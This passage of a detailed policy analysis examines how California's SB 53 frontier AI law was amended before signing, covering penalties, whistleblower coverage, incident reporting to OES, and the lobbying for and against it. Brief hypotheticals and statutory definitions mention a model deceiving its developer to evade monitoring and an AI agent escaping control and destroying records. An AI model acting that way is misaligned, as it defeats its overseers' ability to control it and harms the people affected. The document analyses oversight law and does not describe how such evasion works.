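| Deliberately omits a required test result, with no danger to anyone | $100,000 | $1 million |
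| Knowingly commits a dangerous violation for the first time | $1 million | $1 million |
| Does so again | $10 million | $1 million |

The industry associations complained in their September letter about a $1 million fine for a "possible paperwork error". They had some reason to, although a court would be very unlikely to impose that much for a late document. The final bill also dropped the 30 days that the July text had allowed for correcting a minor first violation.

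The lower cap therefore helps only large developers that repeatedly and knowingly endanger people. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.01 percent of that revenue. The law counts violations separately, so a company that breaks several duties could owe several million dollars. Even so, the penalty for hiding something dangerous a second time may be less than the cost of delaying a product by a day.

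### Contractors and other employees

The July text protected contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on assessing or managing risk. The 5 September text protected only a "covered employee". The privacy committee's staff pointed out that this left out auditors and red-teamers, the outside specialists developers hire to try to defeat a model's safeguards.

The signed law dropped the July text's whistleblower protection for outside contractors, whom companies often hire to run the tests that would reveal a catastrophic risk. Suppose a developer hires a biologist for six weeks to test whether its new model can help with a pathogen, then ignores her finding that it can. Under the July text, she could have told the Attorney General, and the developer could not have used her contract to stop her. The signed law does not protect her, though it does protect a staff member who ran the same tests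 with her.

The new definition also excluded many of the developer's own staff, a change missing from the committee's list. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Earlier versions protected employees whatever their role and applied a similar limit only to contractors and advisers. The September amendments removed the contractors and applied the limit to employees.

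An engineer who works on a model's coding ability may therefore have no protection under the new chapter if she reports evidence that the model is evading its monitoring. Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code still protects her if she reasonably believes that the company has broken the law. But that section does not cover dangers that are legal, which is why Wiener had introduced the whistleblower provisions. Most employees still lack protection for reporting those dangers.

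One of the same amendments, however, widened what employees could report through the anonymous internal channel. The channel had covered catastrophic risks and misleading statements about managing them, and it now also covers any violation of the act's transparency duties.

### Which incidents the state hears about

In July, a critical safety incident could be a warning of harm to come. A developer had to report the theft of a model's weights, or the first time a model reached one of its danger thresholds, whether or not anyone had suffered. The final definition has four parts:

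- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- outside a test designed to provoke it, a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

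All but the last require harm. Property damage from a loss of control of a model no longer counts unless it is large enough to qualify as a catastrophe. If an AI agent escaped its developer's control and destroyed $200 million worth of a bank's records without injuring anyone, the July text would have required a report, but the signed law would not.

#### A theft that injures nobody

Suppose thieves copy the weights of a frontier model that can help a novice make a biological weapon. Its developer, a company with $3 billion in revenue, discovers the theft on 1 March. The thieves have not yet used the model, and nobody has been hurt.

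Under the July text, the theft was a critical safety incident as soon as it happened. The company had to report it to the Attorney General by 16 March. If it learned that the thieves were about to attack someone, it also had to warn the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. If it had knowingly hidden the theft, it could have faced a penalty of up to $1 million, because failing to report it created a material risk of death.

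Under the signed law, the company does not have to report the theft to OES by 16 March or any other date, because the theft has not resulted in death or bodily injury. Keeping it secret does not violate the reporting rules, so it carries no penalty.

The 24-hour rule does not fill the gap. It covers only a "critical safety incident" that could kill or seriously injure people at any moment, and a theft does not count as one until it has killed or injured someone. Read literally, the rule does not require a company to report a theft before then, even if people are about to die. The committee's staff gave the example of a developer detecting that its model had helped someone develop a biological weapon. The rule seems to have the same problem there if nobody has yet released the weapon.

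If the thieves release a pathogen in June and people fall ill, the theft becomes reportable, and the company has 15 days from discovering the incident to tell OES. By then the authorities would have lost three months they could have spent looking for the thieves.

The state might still hear about the theft in March. An employee responsible for such risks could report it to the Attorney General if she reasonably believed that it posed a specific and substantial danger to the public. If the company had promised in its frontier AI framework to report stolen weights, it would have to do so. Without such a promise, it could stay silent, though it could not lawfully make a misleading statement about the resulting catastrophic risk.

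The July definition covered any unauthorised access to a model's weights. Read broadly, this included an employee who opened the wrong folder, so there was good reason to narrow it. The working group had also wanted a short list of reportable harms. But legislators could have limited the rule to cases where someone outside the company obtained a usable copy. Requiring an injury instead excludes serious thefts as well as trivial incidents, and it delays the report until someone has been hurt, when it is least useful.

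### From the Attorney General to OES

The 5 September amendments also redirected reports from developers and the public to OES, the state's emergency agency. OES must review the developers' reports and, from 2027, send the Legislature and the governor an annual summary without company names. The Attorney General still receives the whistleblower reports and summarises them separately.

Sending incident reports to OES instead of the Attorney General makes practical sense. In July, the privacy committee's staff had doubted that the Attorney General was the right official to respond to an emergency, and OES already coordinates the state's response to fires and earthquakes. But the Attorney General is still the only official who can sue a company for failing to report, and he now depends on OES to know what companies have reported. OES may share the reports with him but does not have to.

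The largest reduction in public disclosure affected large developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The July text required developers to publish these assessments. The signed law instead requires them to send OES a summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and gives to OES in writing. The public cannot obtain these summaries under the California Public Records Act, and OES must restrict them to staff with a specific need to see them. The official digest of the signed law mistakenly describes the summaries as covering risk from "internet use" instead of "internal use".

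Wiener told the privacy committee that the models concerned had not yet been publicly deployed. His point has some merit, because an account of how an unreleased model evaded its monitoring might help a competitor or an attacker. A company may also write more frankly if only the agency will read it. The three-month default is also firmer than the July rule, which let each developer set its own schedule.

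But only OES can judge whether the assessments are any good, and it has no particular expertise in AI. Its annual report has to cover incidents but not internal use, and the provision that lets it share incident and whistleblower reports with other officials doesn't mention summaries of the assessments. A troubling assessment could therefore go no further than OES. The industry associations objected even to this arrangement, calling the three-month schedule unnecessary and raising concerns about hackers.

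### Looser promises and new exceptions

Until 5 September, the bill would have required large developers to describe their safety practices "in specific detail". The final text requires a framework that describes how the developer "approaches" a list of subjects, such as defining thresholds, protecting model weights and using outside evaluators. The industry associations thanked Wiener for reducing the level of detail.

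This change matters more because legislators also deleted the audits. The July bill discouraged vague promises in two ways, both of which legislators removed within a week: it required detail, and it required an auditor to report any part of the protocol that was too unclear to check.

The late amendments also narrowed the transparency report. A large developer no longer has to explain why it decided to release a model. It must summarise the extent to which outside evaluators took part, but it does not have to disclose how much time they had, how much access they got or what it forbade them to say. The working group had wanted all three published.

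The committee's list also omits the removal of the shutdown disclosure requirement. The 2 September text still required a developer to state whether it could shut down the copies of a model under its control, but the final bill does not.

The ban on false statements gained an exception for statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. An executive who tells reporters that a model cannot help with biological weapons is protected if she relied on careful tests that later prove flawed, but probably not if she sincerely believed it without ever asking for the test results. The exception seems fair, since knowledge about AI risk changes quickly and companies might otherwise say as little as possible. It also means the Attorney General would need evidence of what the company knew at the time, and he no longer has an auditor's summary to start from.

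The definition of catastrophic risk gained several exceptions too:

- A model's output does not count if people could already get substantially similar information from a public source. The source cannot be another foundation model, so a developer cannot excuse its chatbot by pointing to a competitor's.
- Harm from a model combined with other software does not count if the model did not contribute materially.
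- Lawful activity by the federal government does not count.
- A fall in the value of shares does not count as property damage. If a model carried out a cyberattack that wiped $5 billion off a company's market value but did little other damage, it would not meet the $1 billion test.

The first exception follows the working group's advice to look at the danger a model adds to existing technology. The exception for shares is harder to assess. Without it, a fall in share price after a bad product launch might have seemed relevant to the law, but it was unlikely to qualify, because the loss also had to come from a weapon, an unsupervised crime or cyberattack, or a loss of control.

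Finally, the amendments overrode any rules that cities, counties or other local bodies adopted on or after 1 January 2025 about how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, could no longer add rules of this kind. The clause is narrow, so a city can still regulate other matters, such as how its police use AI. Developers no longer faced the prospect of different catastrophic-risk rules in different cities, though the privacy committee identified no local rule in its analysis that the clause would have overturned.

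### Who negotiated the changes?

Wiener told the privacy committee on 11 September that after the July hearing he had "worked intensively with stakeholders including the administration" and then taken the floor amendments, according to the CalMatters transcript. Adam Billen, vice president of public policy at Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, told the committee that the final round of amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and stakeholders.

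Newsom's staff helped negotiate the 5 September text before it reached his desk. Wiener, who wrote the bill, and one of its sponsors both said so publicly, and neither had an obvious reason to invent it. It also fits Wiener's remark in July that he needed the administration on board.

Neither of them said which changes the administration wanted, but there is one clue in the text. The amendments moved the job of receiving incident reports from the Attorney General, whom voters elect separately, to OES. They also removed the Attorney General's power to update the bill's definitions. CDT instead sends the Legislature yearly recommendations, and only a new law can change the definitions. Both OES and CDT answer to the governor. An administration might well ask for these changes, either to have more influence over AI policy or because it thought its own agencies were better suited to the work.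 But opponents had also objected to the Attorney General's power over the definitions, so the administration may not have been the only one that wanted it removed.

It is even less clear whether the administration wanted the audits removed. Billen was talking about the "most recent final round", which probably means the floor amendments, and the Appropriations Committee had removed the audits a week earlier. The governor's staff may have been involved by then, but neither Billen nor Wiener said so.

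Billen added that the amendments addressed good-faith concerns about large developers, created duties for smaller ones and aligned the bill more closely with the working group's recommendations. The last claim is partly true. The shorter list of incidents fits the group's advice to start narrowly, and the amendments gave officials regular information about internal use. But the group had wanted more public information about outside testing and had spoken well of third-party audits, and the final bill was further from the group's report on both points than the July version was.

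### What happened to the audit idea in 2026?

SB 53 was one of several California bills to lose an audit requirement. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), a staff analysis for a hearing on 1 July 2026, lists others. An earlier version of SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, required regular outside audits. SB 503, on AI in health care, also lost its audits, and Newsom vetoed AB 1064, a bill on children's use of chatbots, which had included audits at one point. The staff wrote that California had still not enacted an audit requirement for AI systems or models.

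This pattern makes it less likely that SB 53's audit requirement failed because of a flaw in the clause itself. The staff found a possible explanation in a letter from the Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations, who wrote that the AI auditing system was "virtually non-existent", with no settled procedures or professional rules for auditors. The staff concluded that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for deciding who could audit and by what standards, rather than a lack of interest.

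In 2026, the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which largely copies SB 53 and uses the same $500 million revenue threshold, but requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance. By 1 July, Governor JB Pritzker had signalled that he would sign the bill, and OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly supported it.

Illinois requires stricter audits than the ones California deleted from its bill. An auditor must assess the developer's internal controls, explain any material failure to comply, disclose conflicts of interest and describe the methods used. The developer must publish a high-level summary on its website. In California's version, the summary would have gone to the Attorney General, who would have reported it without the company's name. Both bills had auditors check compliance rather than decide whether a model was safe, so a company with a weak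 framework could pass either audit.

California lawmakers instead took up two bills to regulate the auditors themselves. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, would create a seven-member commission to write standards for assessing AI systems. Some standards would be used to check whether a system complied with state law, and others to check whether it went well beyond the minimum. The commission would also decide when to suspend or remove an auditor. AB 1405, by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would set up the register of auditors, and SB 813 would take effect only if AB 1405 became law. As of 1 July 2026, SB 813 had passed the Senate by 31 votes to 7 and was before Bauer-Kahan's committee, while AB 1405 was on the Senate Appropriations Committee's suspense file.

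SB 813 would not require developers to hire auditors, and failing to meet one of its standards would not by itself make a company liable. In July 2025, the privacy committee had hoped that a legal duty starting in 2030 would create a market for auditors. SB 813 and AB 1405 would reverse that order by preparing the auditors first and leaving the duty to a later law.

The Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 813 unless McNerney amended it. The Chamber argued that a seven-member commission could not have enough expertise to set standards for fields as different as medicine, finance and cybersecurity, and that the bill did not make clear whether the standards were advice or rules. These objections to the commission are reasonable, and they also show that building the framework the Chamber had called for would itself be contentious.

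Anthropic's position moved further. In 2024 it had argued for developing third-party testing gradually, because nobody yet knew what the tests should be. In a June 2026 essay, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties and compared frontier models to aircraft, which regulators can ground. That month two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, released a draft federal bill under which licensed auditors would check large frontier developers twice a year.

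## Who lobbied against the bill, and what did they win?

Trade associations did most of the recorded lobbying against SB 53, beginning in July after Wiener rewrote the bill to add the publication and reporting duties. CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association wrote to him on 12 July, four days after the rewrite. These three and the Insights Association, which represents market researchers, registered as "oppose unless amended", meaning they would drop their opposition if he made the changes they wanted.

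Other groups opposed the bill outright. Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, an employers' association, had come out against it by the 16 July hearing. The Consumer Technology Association followed on 12 August and the Business Software Alliance on 21 August.

The campaign against SB 53 was milder than the one against SB 1047. In the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024), a notice to Assembly members, CalChamber and its allies wrote that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could fix SB 1047. In July 2025, they expected amendments to resolve their objections to SB 53. The new bill also lacked much of what they had opposed in the old one. When the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Newsom to veto SB 1047, it complained about liability, shutdown requirements and checks on the customers of computing companies.

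### The outright opponents

Chamber of Progress argued that the definition of catastrophic risk was too vague, and that the state might investigate a company for what its model could enable rather than for anything the model had done. Its letter, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection reprinted in July, put "materially likely" in quotation marks as if the phrase came from the definition, but the July text referred instead to a "foreseeable and material risk".

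The association also claimed that developers would have to plan for "every conceivable misuse scenario". That was an exaggeration, since the protocol dealt only with catastrophic risk and let developers choose their own tests. Chamber of Progress argued more convincingly that a company may reveal something about a redacted passage by explaining why it removed it. But the bill required an explanation only as far as the reason for the redaction allowed, which should prevent most such disclosures.

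The Consumer Technology Association (2025), which represents more than 1,200 companies, asked Newsom to veto SB 53 and four other AI bills if they reached him unchanged. It reminded him that he had vetoed SB 1047 and said signing any of the five would probably lower California's position in the association's scorecard of innovation-friendly states.

Its main objection to SB 53 was the audit requirement, which the privacy committee had added less than four weeks earlier. Like Chamber of Progress, it also complained about the compute cost test that Wiener had already deleted, and it criticised New York's bill for an audit requirement that legislators there had removed. These mistakes do not affect the argument about audits in California, but they suggest that some of the associations were reusing old material instead of reading each new version.

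The Business Software Alliance (2025) made a more careful case in a letter to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, the day after the committee placed SB 53 on its suspense file. It preferred a single national law and thought California should regulate high-risk uses of AI instead of foundation models in general. It argued that a model that supports a hospital needs different safeguards from one that writes recipes, and that a business customer with its own safety staff can manage risks that an individual cannot.

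The alliance repeated the familiar worry that the auditing field was immature. It added that an auditor might need access to trade secrets or users' personal information, and that the bill did not protect confidential material in the summary sent to the state. It suggested internal assessments instead, which would avoid the confidentiality problem but leave the company to judge its own compliance.

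The alliance's best example concerned incident reports. If a clerical error gave an employee temporary access to a model's weights and she changed nothing, the July text would still have required the company to report it to the Attorney General. The alliance also asked whether the 15-day deadline began when the company first suspected an incident, reasonably believed one had occurred, or confirmed it. The September amendments fixed the clerical error problem but did not clarify when the deadline begins, which is still the day the developer discovers the incident.

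OpenAI and Microsoft both belong to the Business Software Alliance, but neither registered its own position with the privacy committee. At the September hearing, Diane Dixon, the committee's vice chair, asked Wiener why the large platforms had not taken a position. He replied that he could not speak for them, according to the transcript published by CalMatters. Membership of an association offers a partial answer, because a company can have its association oppose a bill without signing the letter itself. But membership is weak evidence of what any one company wanted. CalChamber's coalition acknowledged that companies disagreed about parts of SB 53 and warned legislators against giving some of them an advantage over others.

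### What CalChamber and its allies wanted

The coalition's July letter was the most useful to Wiener because much of it listed possible amendments. The coalition pointed out that the bill defined three overlapping terms: catastrophic risk, dangerous capability and critical safety incident. It objected that the harm could come from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", which made "single incident" almost meaningless. It also asked him to exclude harms to which a model had not materially contributed, and risks from information that was already public.

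CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association wrote again in September, after the floor amendments. They thanked Wiener for the improvements but kept their position. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection printed most of that letter too. The groups repeated their objection to the revenue test and made several demands about developers' duties and the consequences of failing to meet them.

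#### Models that others have modified

When a developer releases a model's weights, other companies can train it further and sell their own versions. The associations wanted the law to state that the original developer had no duties for a model that an unaffiliated company had substantially modified.

The associations argued in July that reporting duties made little sense for a developer whose published model has been modified and sold by another company. Suppose a large developer publishes a model's weights. A start-up removes the safeguards and sells the modified model, and a customer uses it in an attack that kills 60 people. The developer may learn of the attack from the news. It has no record of what the customer asked the model, and it cannot switch the model off.

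Supporters did not answer this demand in the letters the committee reprinted. Wiener came closest at the hearing, when he praised the release of open models but added that developers can design a model to be harder to misuse. That is a reason to make the original developer assess the risk before release, but it does not settle who should report an incident a year later.

The signed law does not settle this either. A developer must report incidents involving "its frontier models", and a court might have to decide whether the start-up's version still counts as one of them. The reporting deadline at least does not start until the developer discovers the incident.

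#### Trade secrets and security

In July, the coalition compared publishing a developer's cybersecurity practices in detail to a bank posting the location of its cameras online. The comparison was unfair because the bill already let developers redact information to protect their cybersecurity or trade secrets. Wiener repeated this point in September and added that assessments of internally used models would go to OES in confidence.

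The associations also argued that the law should exempt trade secrets and other confidential information from disclosure entirely, instead of requiring developers to justify each redaction. This would have saved companies some work, but it would also have made it hard for readers to tell whether a company had left something out to protect its security or to avoid embarrassment.

The associations also worried that criminals or foreign governments might steal the summaries from OES, which is a reasonable concern about any government database. To support it, they cited the working group's advice to be cautious about specific vulnerabilities and to warn those who could fix them "prior to broader disclosure", but a confidential summary sent to one state agency is not a broad disclosure.

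#### Whistleblowers

The associations saw no need for a whistleblower law for one industry. They wrote that existing laws protect employees who report illegal conduct, and that this makes it clear which reports qualify. They argued that a law protecting reports of danger would be harder to apply because researchers often disagree about what is risky.

Secure AI Project, one of the sponsors, had already given the supporters' answer in July by quoting the working group on dangerous conduct that breaks no law. The associations replied that Section 6310 of California's Labor Code and the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act covered safety reports. Neither gives much protection to an AI engineer who discovers that her employer's model can help make a pathogen. Section 6310 is about workplace safety, and Sarbanes-Oxley protects people who report fraud at publicly traded companies, which OpenAI and Anthropic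 were not.

Their complaint about vague wording was also inconsistent. They claimed existing law already covered "substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety". A few sentences later, they called SB 53's nearly identical phrase, "specific and substantial danger", inherently subjective.

In July, the coalition had asked only for safeguards against abuse of the whistleblower chapter and a different definition of "employee". It had not argued that the chapter was unnecessary. The associations became more hostile to the chapter even though the September amendments had narrowed it by removing contractors.

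#### Incident deadlines

The associations accepted that 15 days might be a reasonable deadline for reporting an incident, but wanted flexibility because a company might not know all the facts by then. The privacy committee's staff worried that 15 days was too long.

Wiener kept the deadline, but the September text lets a developer correct or add to its report later. The first report needs only a few basic facts, which a company that knows it has had a critical safety incident should be able to write down in two weeks. The associations repeated their complaint without mentioning the new clause, perhaps because they had copied the complaint from the July letter.

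#### Time to correct violations, and penalties

In September the associations repeated their July request for at least 60 days to correct a violation. They also objected to the size of the penalties.

A right to correct violations makes sense when a company publishes its framework a week late, but much less sense when it fails to report an incident. If a developer hides a mass poisoning, and the Attorney General finds out and gives notice, a report 60 days later will not help anyone respond. The committee's July version accounted for this by limiting its 30-day correction period to minor first violations. The final text dropped that period, which left the associations worse off on this point than they had been in July.

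The bill's supporters argued for penalties on the grounds that companies had already promised to do most of what it required. Adam Billen of Encode told the committee that SB 53 would be the first law to hold them to those promises. A penalty would not hold companies to their promises very well if they could always avoid it by complying after the state had caught them.

### What they won

The table compares the main demands with the signed law. Most of the demands come from the coalition's two letters. The demand to remove the audits came from CalChamber at the July hearing and from the two August letters.

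| Demand | Signed law | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the independent audits | No audits | Won |
| Require less detail about safety practices | Developers describe how they "approach" each subject | Won |
| Accept existing model cards, with only a high-level summary of evaluations | A model card can serve as the transparency report; large developers summarise their assessments | Won |
| Simplify the overlapping definitions of risk | One definition, limited to a single incident | Won |
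| Exclude public information and immaterial contributions | Both excluded, with conditions | Won |
| Remove the Attorney General's power to redefine who is covered | Only the Legislature can change the definitions | Won |
| Punish false statements only if they are intentional, or at least reckless | Exception for statements that are both reasonable and in good faith | Partly won |
| Do not count contractors as employees | Contractors have no protection under the new chapter | Won, and more |
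| No special whistleblower law for AI | A narrower chapter remains | Lost |
| No duties for models that others have substantially modified | No explicit exemption | Lost |
| Allow redaction of any confidential or proprietary information | Redaction only for listed reasons, which the developer must explain | Lost |
| A flexible deadline for incident reports | 15 days, with a right to amend the report | Mostly lost |
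| At least 60 days to correct violations | None | Lost |
| Lower or more proportionate penalties | One limit of $1 million, with the amount depending on severity | Partly won |
| Base coverage on a model's risk instead of the developer's size | Compute and revenue thresholds | Lost |

The associations won most of what they wanted on the content of the published documents, most clearly on the transparency report. In July they had asked for a "high-level summary of evaluations and the involvement of third-party assessments", and the September text requires large developers to publish little more than that. They won much less on deadlines and on the right to correct violations, and the whistleblower chapter stayed in the bill.

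The associations objected that calling contractors "employees" might cause trouble in other areas of employment law. They suggested a new term, "covered person", that would protect both employees and contractors. Legislators instead made a concession the associations had not requested, removing contractors, including the outside experts who test models, from the law's protection.

It is harder to say how much of this was due to lobbying. The privacy committee's staff presented the changes as a response to opponents, which is good evidence that the associations influenced the amendments as a whole. But the governor's administration may have wanted some of them for its own reasons. Several of the coalition's suggestions were also improvements, such as its criticism of a badly drafted definition that referred to both a single incident and a course of conduct.

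Nathan Calvin of Encode told the newsletter Transformer that he thought some opponents could never be satisfied. The September letter gives this view some support, especially where it goes further than the July one. But the associations had asked in July for longer deadlines, a right to correct violations and clearer rules for modified models, and they had not got them. Their position was to oppose the bill unless it was amended, so they were entitled to keep opposing it.

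### Investors and political committees

Venture capital firms were among the loudest opponents of SB 1047, the earlier bill. Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator warned that it would stifle "Little Tech", according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* (early September 2025). Opponents also claimed that developers could go to jail if someone misused their products, which Transformer considered misleading.

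Neither firm was on the privacy committee's list of registered opponents of SB 53. Transformer reported that the industry was still resisting the bill, but mostly in Wiener's office, with few public articles. Opponents' complaints had shifted to needless paperwork, the exposure of trade secrets and a patchwork of different state laws. Transformer did not separate the investors' arguments from those of the trade associations, so it is unclear how much of this private lobbying either firm did.

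The first complaint is weak coming from start-up investors, because SB 53 requires little or nothing of companies with low revenue. The investors had more reason to worry about precedent, since a state that regulates the largest developers this year may regulate smaller ones later.

#### The interstate commerce argument

The complaint about a patchwork of state laws can also be made as a constitutional argument. The US Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate trade between the states. Courts have inferred from this that a state may not discriminate against out-of-state businesses or burden interstate trade too heavily, even if Congress has passed no law on the subject. Lawyers call this rule the dormant Commerce Clause.

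Andreessen Horowitz's policy staff argued in September 2025 that many state AI bills risked violating the Constitution's Commerce Clause, which limits states' power to burden interstate commerce. A developer usually trains one model and offers it throughout the country, so a California rule on managing that model's risks also affects customers in Ohio. If other states pass different rules, the company must either satisfy all of them or stop selling in some places, and the burden of California's choice then falls partly on people who cannot vote there.

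SB 53 would probably survive such a challenge. Wiener told the privacy committee that the law applies to companies that do business in California, so it does not favour local developers over those based in Texas. Courts strike down an even-handed law only if its burden on interstate trade is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although the state buys nearly all its pork from elsewhere. Farmers had to change their buildings to comply with that ban, whereas a developer can comply with much of SB 53 by publishing documents that can serve readers in every state.

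The argument would be stronger if the law controlled how companies train their models, or if two states imposed duties that no company could meet at once. The associations identify no such conflict involving SB 53 in their letters. Their complaint about the cost of complying with many state laws is serious, but it is mainly an argument for Congress to act, not a reason for a court to strike down this law.

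#### Leading the Future and Meta California

Two new super PACs appeared in August 2025, while SB 53 was in the Assembly. Super PACs are political committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with the candidates they support. Transformer reported that Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman were backing one, Leading the Future. Meta created the other, Meta California.

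Transformer described the two committees' purpose as discouraging AI regulation "at all costs", which is the publication's judgement and not an aim either committee has stated. Money for future elections is different from lobbying on a particular bill, but it can still influence legislators who expect to face voters the next year and want to avoid well-funded opposition. The committees had little time to affect SB 53 in this way, because the bill passed within weeks of their launch. Legislators narrowed the bill during those weeks, but CalChamber and others had been asking for many of the same changes since July.

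Meta itself took no formal position on SB 53 before the privacy committee. It may have had more to lose than its competitors. Transformer noted that most frontier AI companies had signed the European Union's code of practice, which commits them to develop safety frameworks and model cards, and that Meta was the exception. The signatories had already begun much of the work that SB 53 would require.

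OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom in August about letting federal or European commitments count as compliance with state law. Politico had reported that the company had hired more than half a dozen lobbyists with links to the Democratic Party over the previous year, including Lehane. Transformer suggested that Ron Conway, a venture capitalist and longtime ally of Newsom, might persuade the governor that SB 53 was too close to the bill he had vetoed, but gave no evidence that Conway had tried.

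### What lobbying disclosures can show

California requires organisations that employ lobbyists to report their spending every three months. The report for July to September 2025 covers the period from Wiener's rewrite of SB 53 to Newsom's signature. Lobbying includes attempts to influence the governor's decision on a bill as well as meetings with legislators.

An organisation must list the bills it lobbied on and the total it spent, but it does not have to say how much it spent on each bill or whether it supported or opposed each one. A reader can therefore find out that a company lobbied on SB 53, which lobbying firm it paid, and whether its total spending rose that quarter, but not how much it spent on SB 53.

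Total lobbying spending is a poor guide to how much was spent on SB 53, because one payment can cover several bills. The Consumer Technology Association's four-page letter to Newsom opposed five bills, on subjects that included automated decisions at work and AI in health care. If the association paid a lobbyist to discuss all five in one meeting, no accounting rule could determine exactly how much of the fee was for SB 53. Dividing the fee equally would be arbitrary, and attributing all of it to the best-known bill would be worse. The same problem affects supporters' totals. Anthropic sent a lobbyist to the September hearing to endorse SB 53, and its spending would appear in the same kind of report as an opponent's.

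## Who campaigned for the bill, and how?

Encode, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53. They wrote to legislators and gathered endorsements, at first mostly from AI safety groups and later from unions, children's groups, the University of California and one of the companies the bill would regulate.

### The three sponsors

Encode, which campaigns on AI policy, had three full-time employees in 2025, according to Goldman's *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (2025). Sneha Revanur founded Encode in 2020, when she was 15, and was still in college when Newsom signed the bill. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, handled much of the work on SB 53.

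Encode turned to the July rewrite of SB 53 right after campaigning against a proposed federal ban on state AI laws. In a July press release under the name Encode AI, the group wrote that it had led five open letters in six weeks, on behalf of more than 150 organisations and 850 parents. It probably found some of SB 53's later supporters through that campaign.

Secure AI Project works on the safety practices of AI developers. Its co-founder Thomas Woodside described the purpose of SB 53 as "visibility" into how developers keep their systems secure. The group and its allies wrote the supporters' July letter to the Assembly privacy committee.

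Economic Security California Action cared most about who owns computing power. A related group, Economic Security Project Action, had co-sponsored SB 1047. Teri Olle, the California group's director, called CalCompute a "public option" for cloud computing and complained that a handful of wealthy companies controlled the existing supply. In *California Assembly Passes SB 53, A World-Leading Advancement of AI Safety* (2025), the group claimed that the bill created CalCompute and ensured access to it for researchers, start-ups and public institutions. This was an overstatement, because the bill only ordered a plan for CalCompute, and only if the Legislature funded the plan.

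The sponsors did not name their donors in Encode's July press release or in their August letter to legislators. OpenAI later complained that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding. Calvin replied that Elon Musk, whom OpenAI suspected of involvement, did not fund the group.

### The August letter

On 7 August, Encode (2025) and 33 other groups and companies wrote to Buffy Wicks, whose Appropriations Committee would soon decide whether the bill advanced. They supported the 17 July version, which still required independent audits.

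The signatories based part of their case on large developers' own statements. These companies had warned that their systems could pose serious risks and had voluntarily promised to manage them, but no law required them to tell the public how they did so or to report serious incidents. The signatories argued that SB 53 would fill this gap without imposing technical standards, because it would only require companies to be open about the methods they had chosen.

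This argument made the bill look easy to comply with, but it also raised the question of what the bill would add if companies were already doing most of what it required. A legal requirement would still matter because a company can abandon a voluntary promise whenever it becomes inconvenient. The signatories left this mostly implicit, and Anthropic said it more directly a month later.

Much of the letter quoted the working group's report to show how the bill matched it. The signatories acknowledged that the report endorsed no particular bill, but called it the "foundation" for SB 53. They linked four of its recommendations to clauses in the bill: publishing safety protocols, publishing test results, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. This was a useful argument to make to a committee of Democrats considering a bill that a Democratic governor might veto. It was also selective,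 because the signatories did not mention the working group's advice against using training compute as the only threshold.

Like the trade associations, they also reused old material. They repeated the July letter's claim that the bill would spare smaller companies, because developers above the compute threshold were spending "hundreds of millions or billions of dollars" on training. By August, the supporters' best evidence for this claim was the revenue test that the privacy committee had added on 17 July, but they did not mention it.

 

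Because Wicks's committee deals with money, the signatories also addressed the bill's cost. They said that CalCompute would cost nothing unless the Legislature chose to fund it, and that the bill would more than pay for itself if the Attorney General won a penalty. The second claim was too optimistic, because the Department of Justice expected to spend about $2 million a year, and a single penalty could cover that only if a company had knowingly endangered people more than once.

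The signatories described the audits in one sentence and did not defend them, although the California Chamber of Commerce had attacked them at the July hearing. Three weeks later the committee deleted the audits. The supporters put their effort into the parts of the bill that were easiest to defend, though a stronger defence of the audits might not have saved them.

### A wider coalition

In April, the Senate Judiciary Committee listed 16 supporters of the bill. By 11 September, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed 56, or 54 if Encode, which appears under three names, is counted once. Many were AI safety groups, such as Redwood Research and the Future of Life Institute, or small technology companies. The newer supporters included the California Federation of Labor Unions, the service workers' union SEIU California and the University of California.

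The committee printed only Anthropic's letter of support, so the other groups' reasons have to be partly inferred. Unions had an obvious interest in CalCompute because the bill gave labour organisations three of the 14 seats on the consortium that would plan the cluster. The plan also had to consider how the cluster could give priority to employing existing public sector workers. The University of California had an even clearer interest because it was the bill's preferred home for the cluster.

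Children's groups had less to gain directly, because SB 53 has no rules about children. Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children's use of technology, supported the bill as a matter of public trust. Bruce Reed, its head of AI, said that Americans needed to know AI was safe if the country was to benefit from it. Other supporters included Mothers Against Media Addiction, ParentsTogether Action and the Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego.

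Oakland Privacy had supported the bill since the spring, when it contained only CalCompute and the whistleblower protections. The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, signed the August letter. The September amendments removed contractors from the whistleblower chapter, but both groups stayed on the list of supporters.

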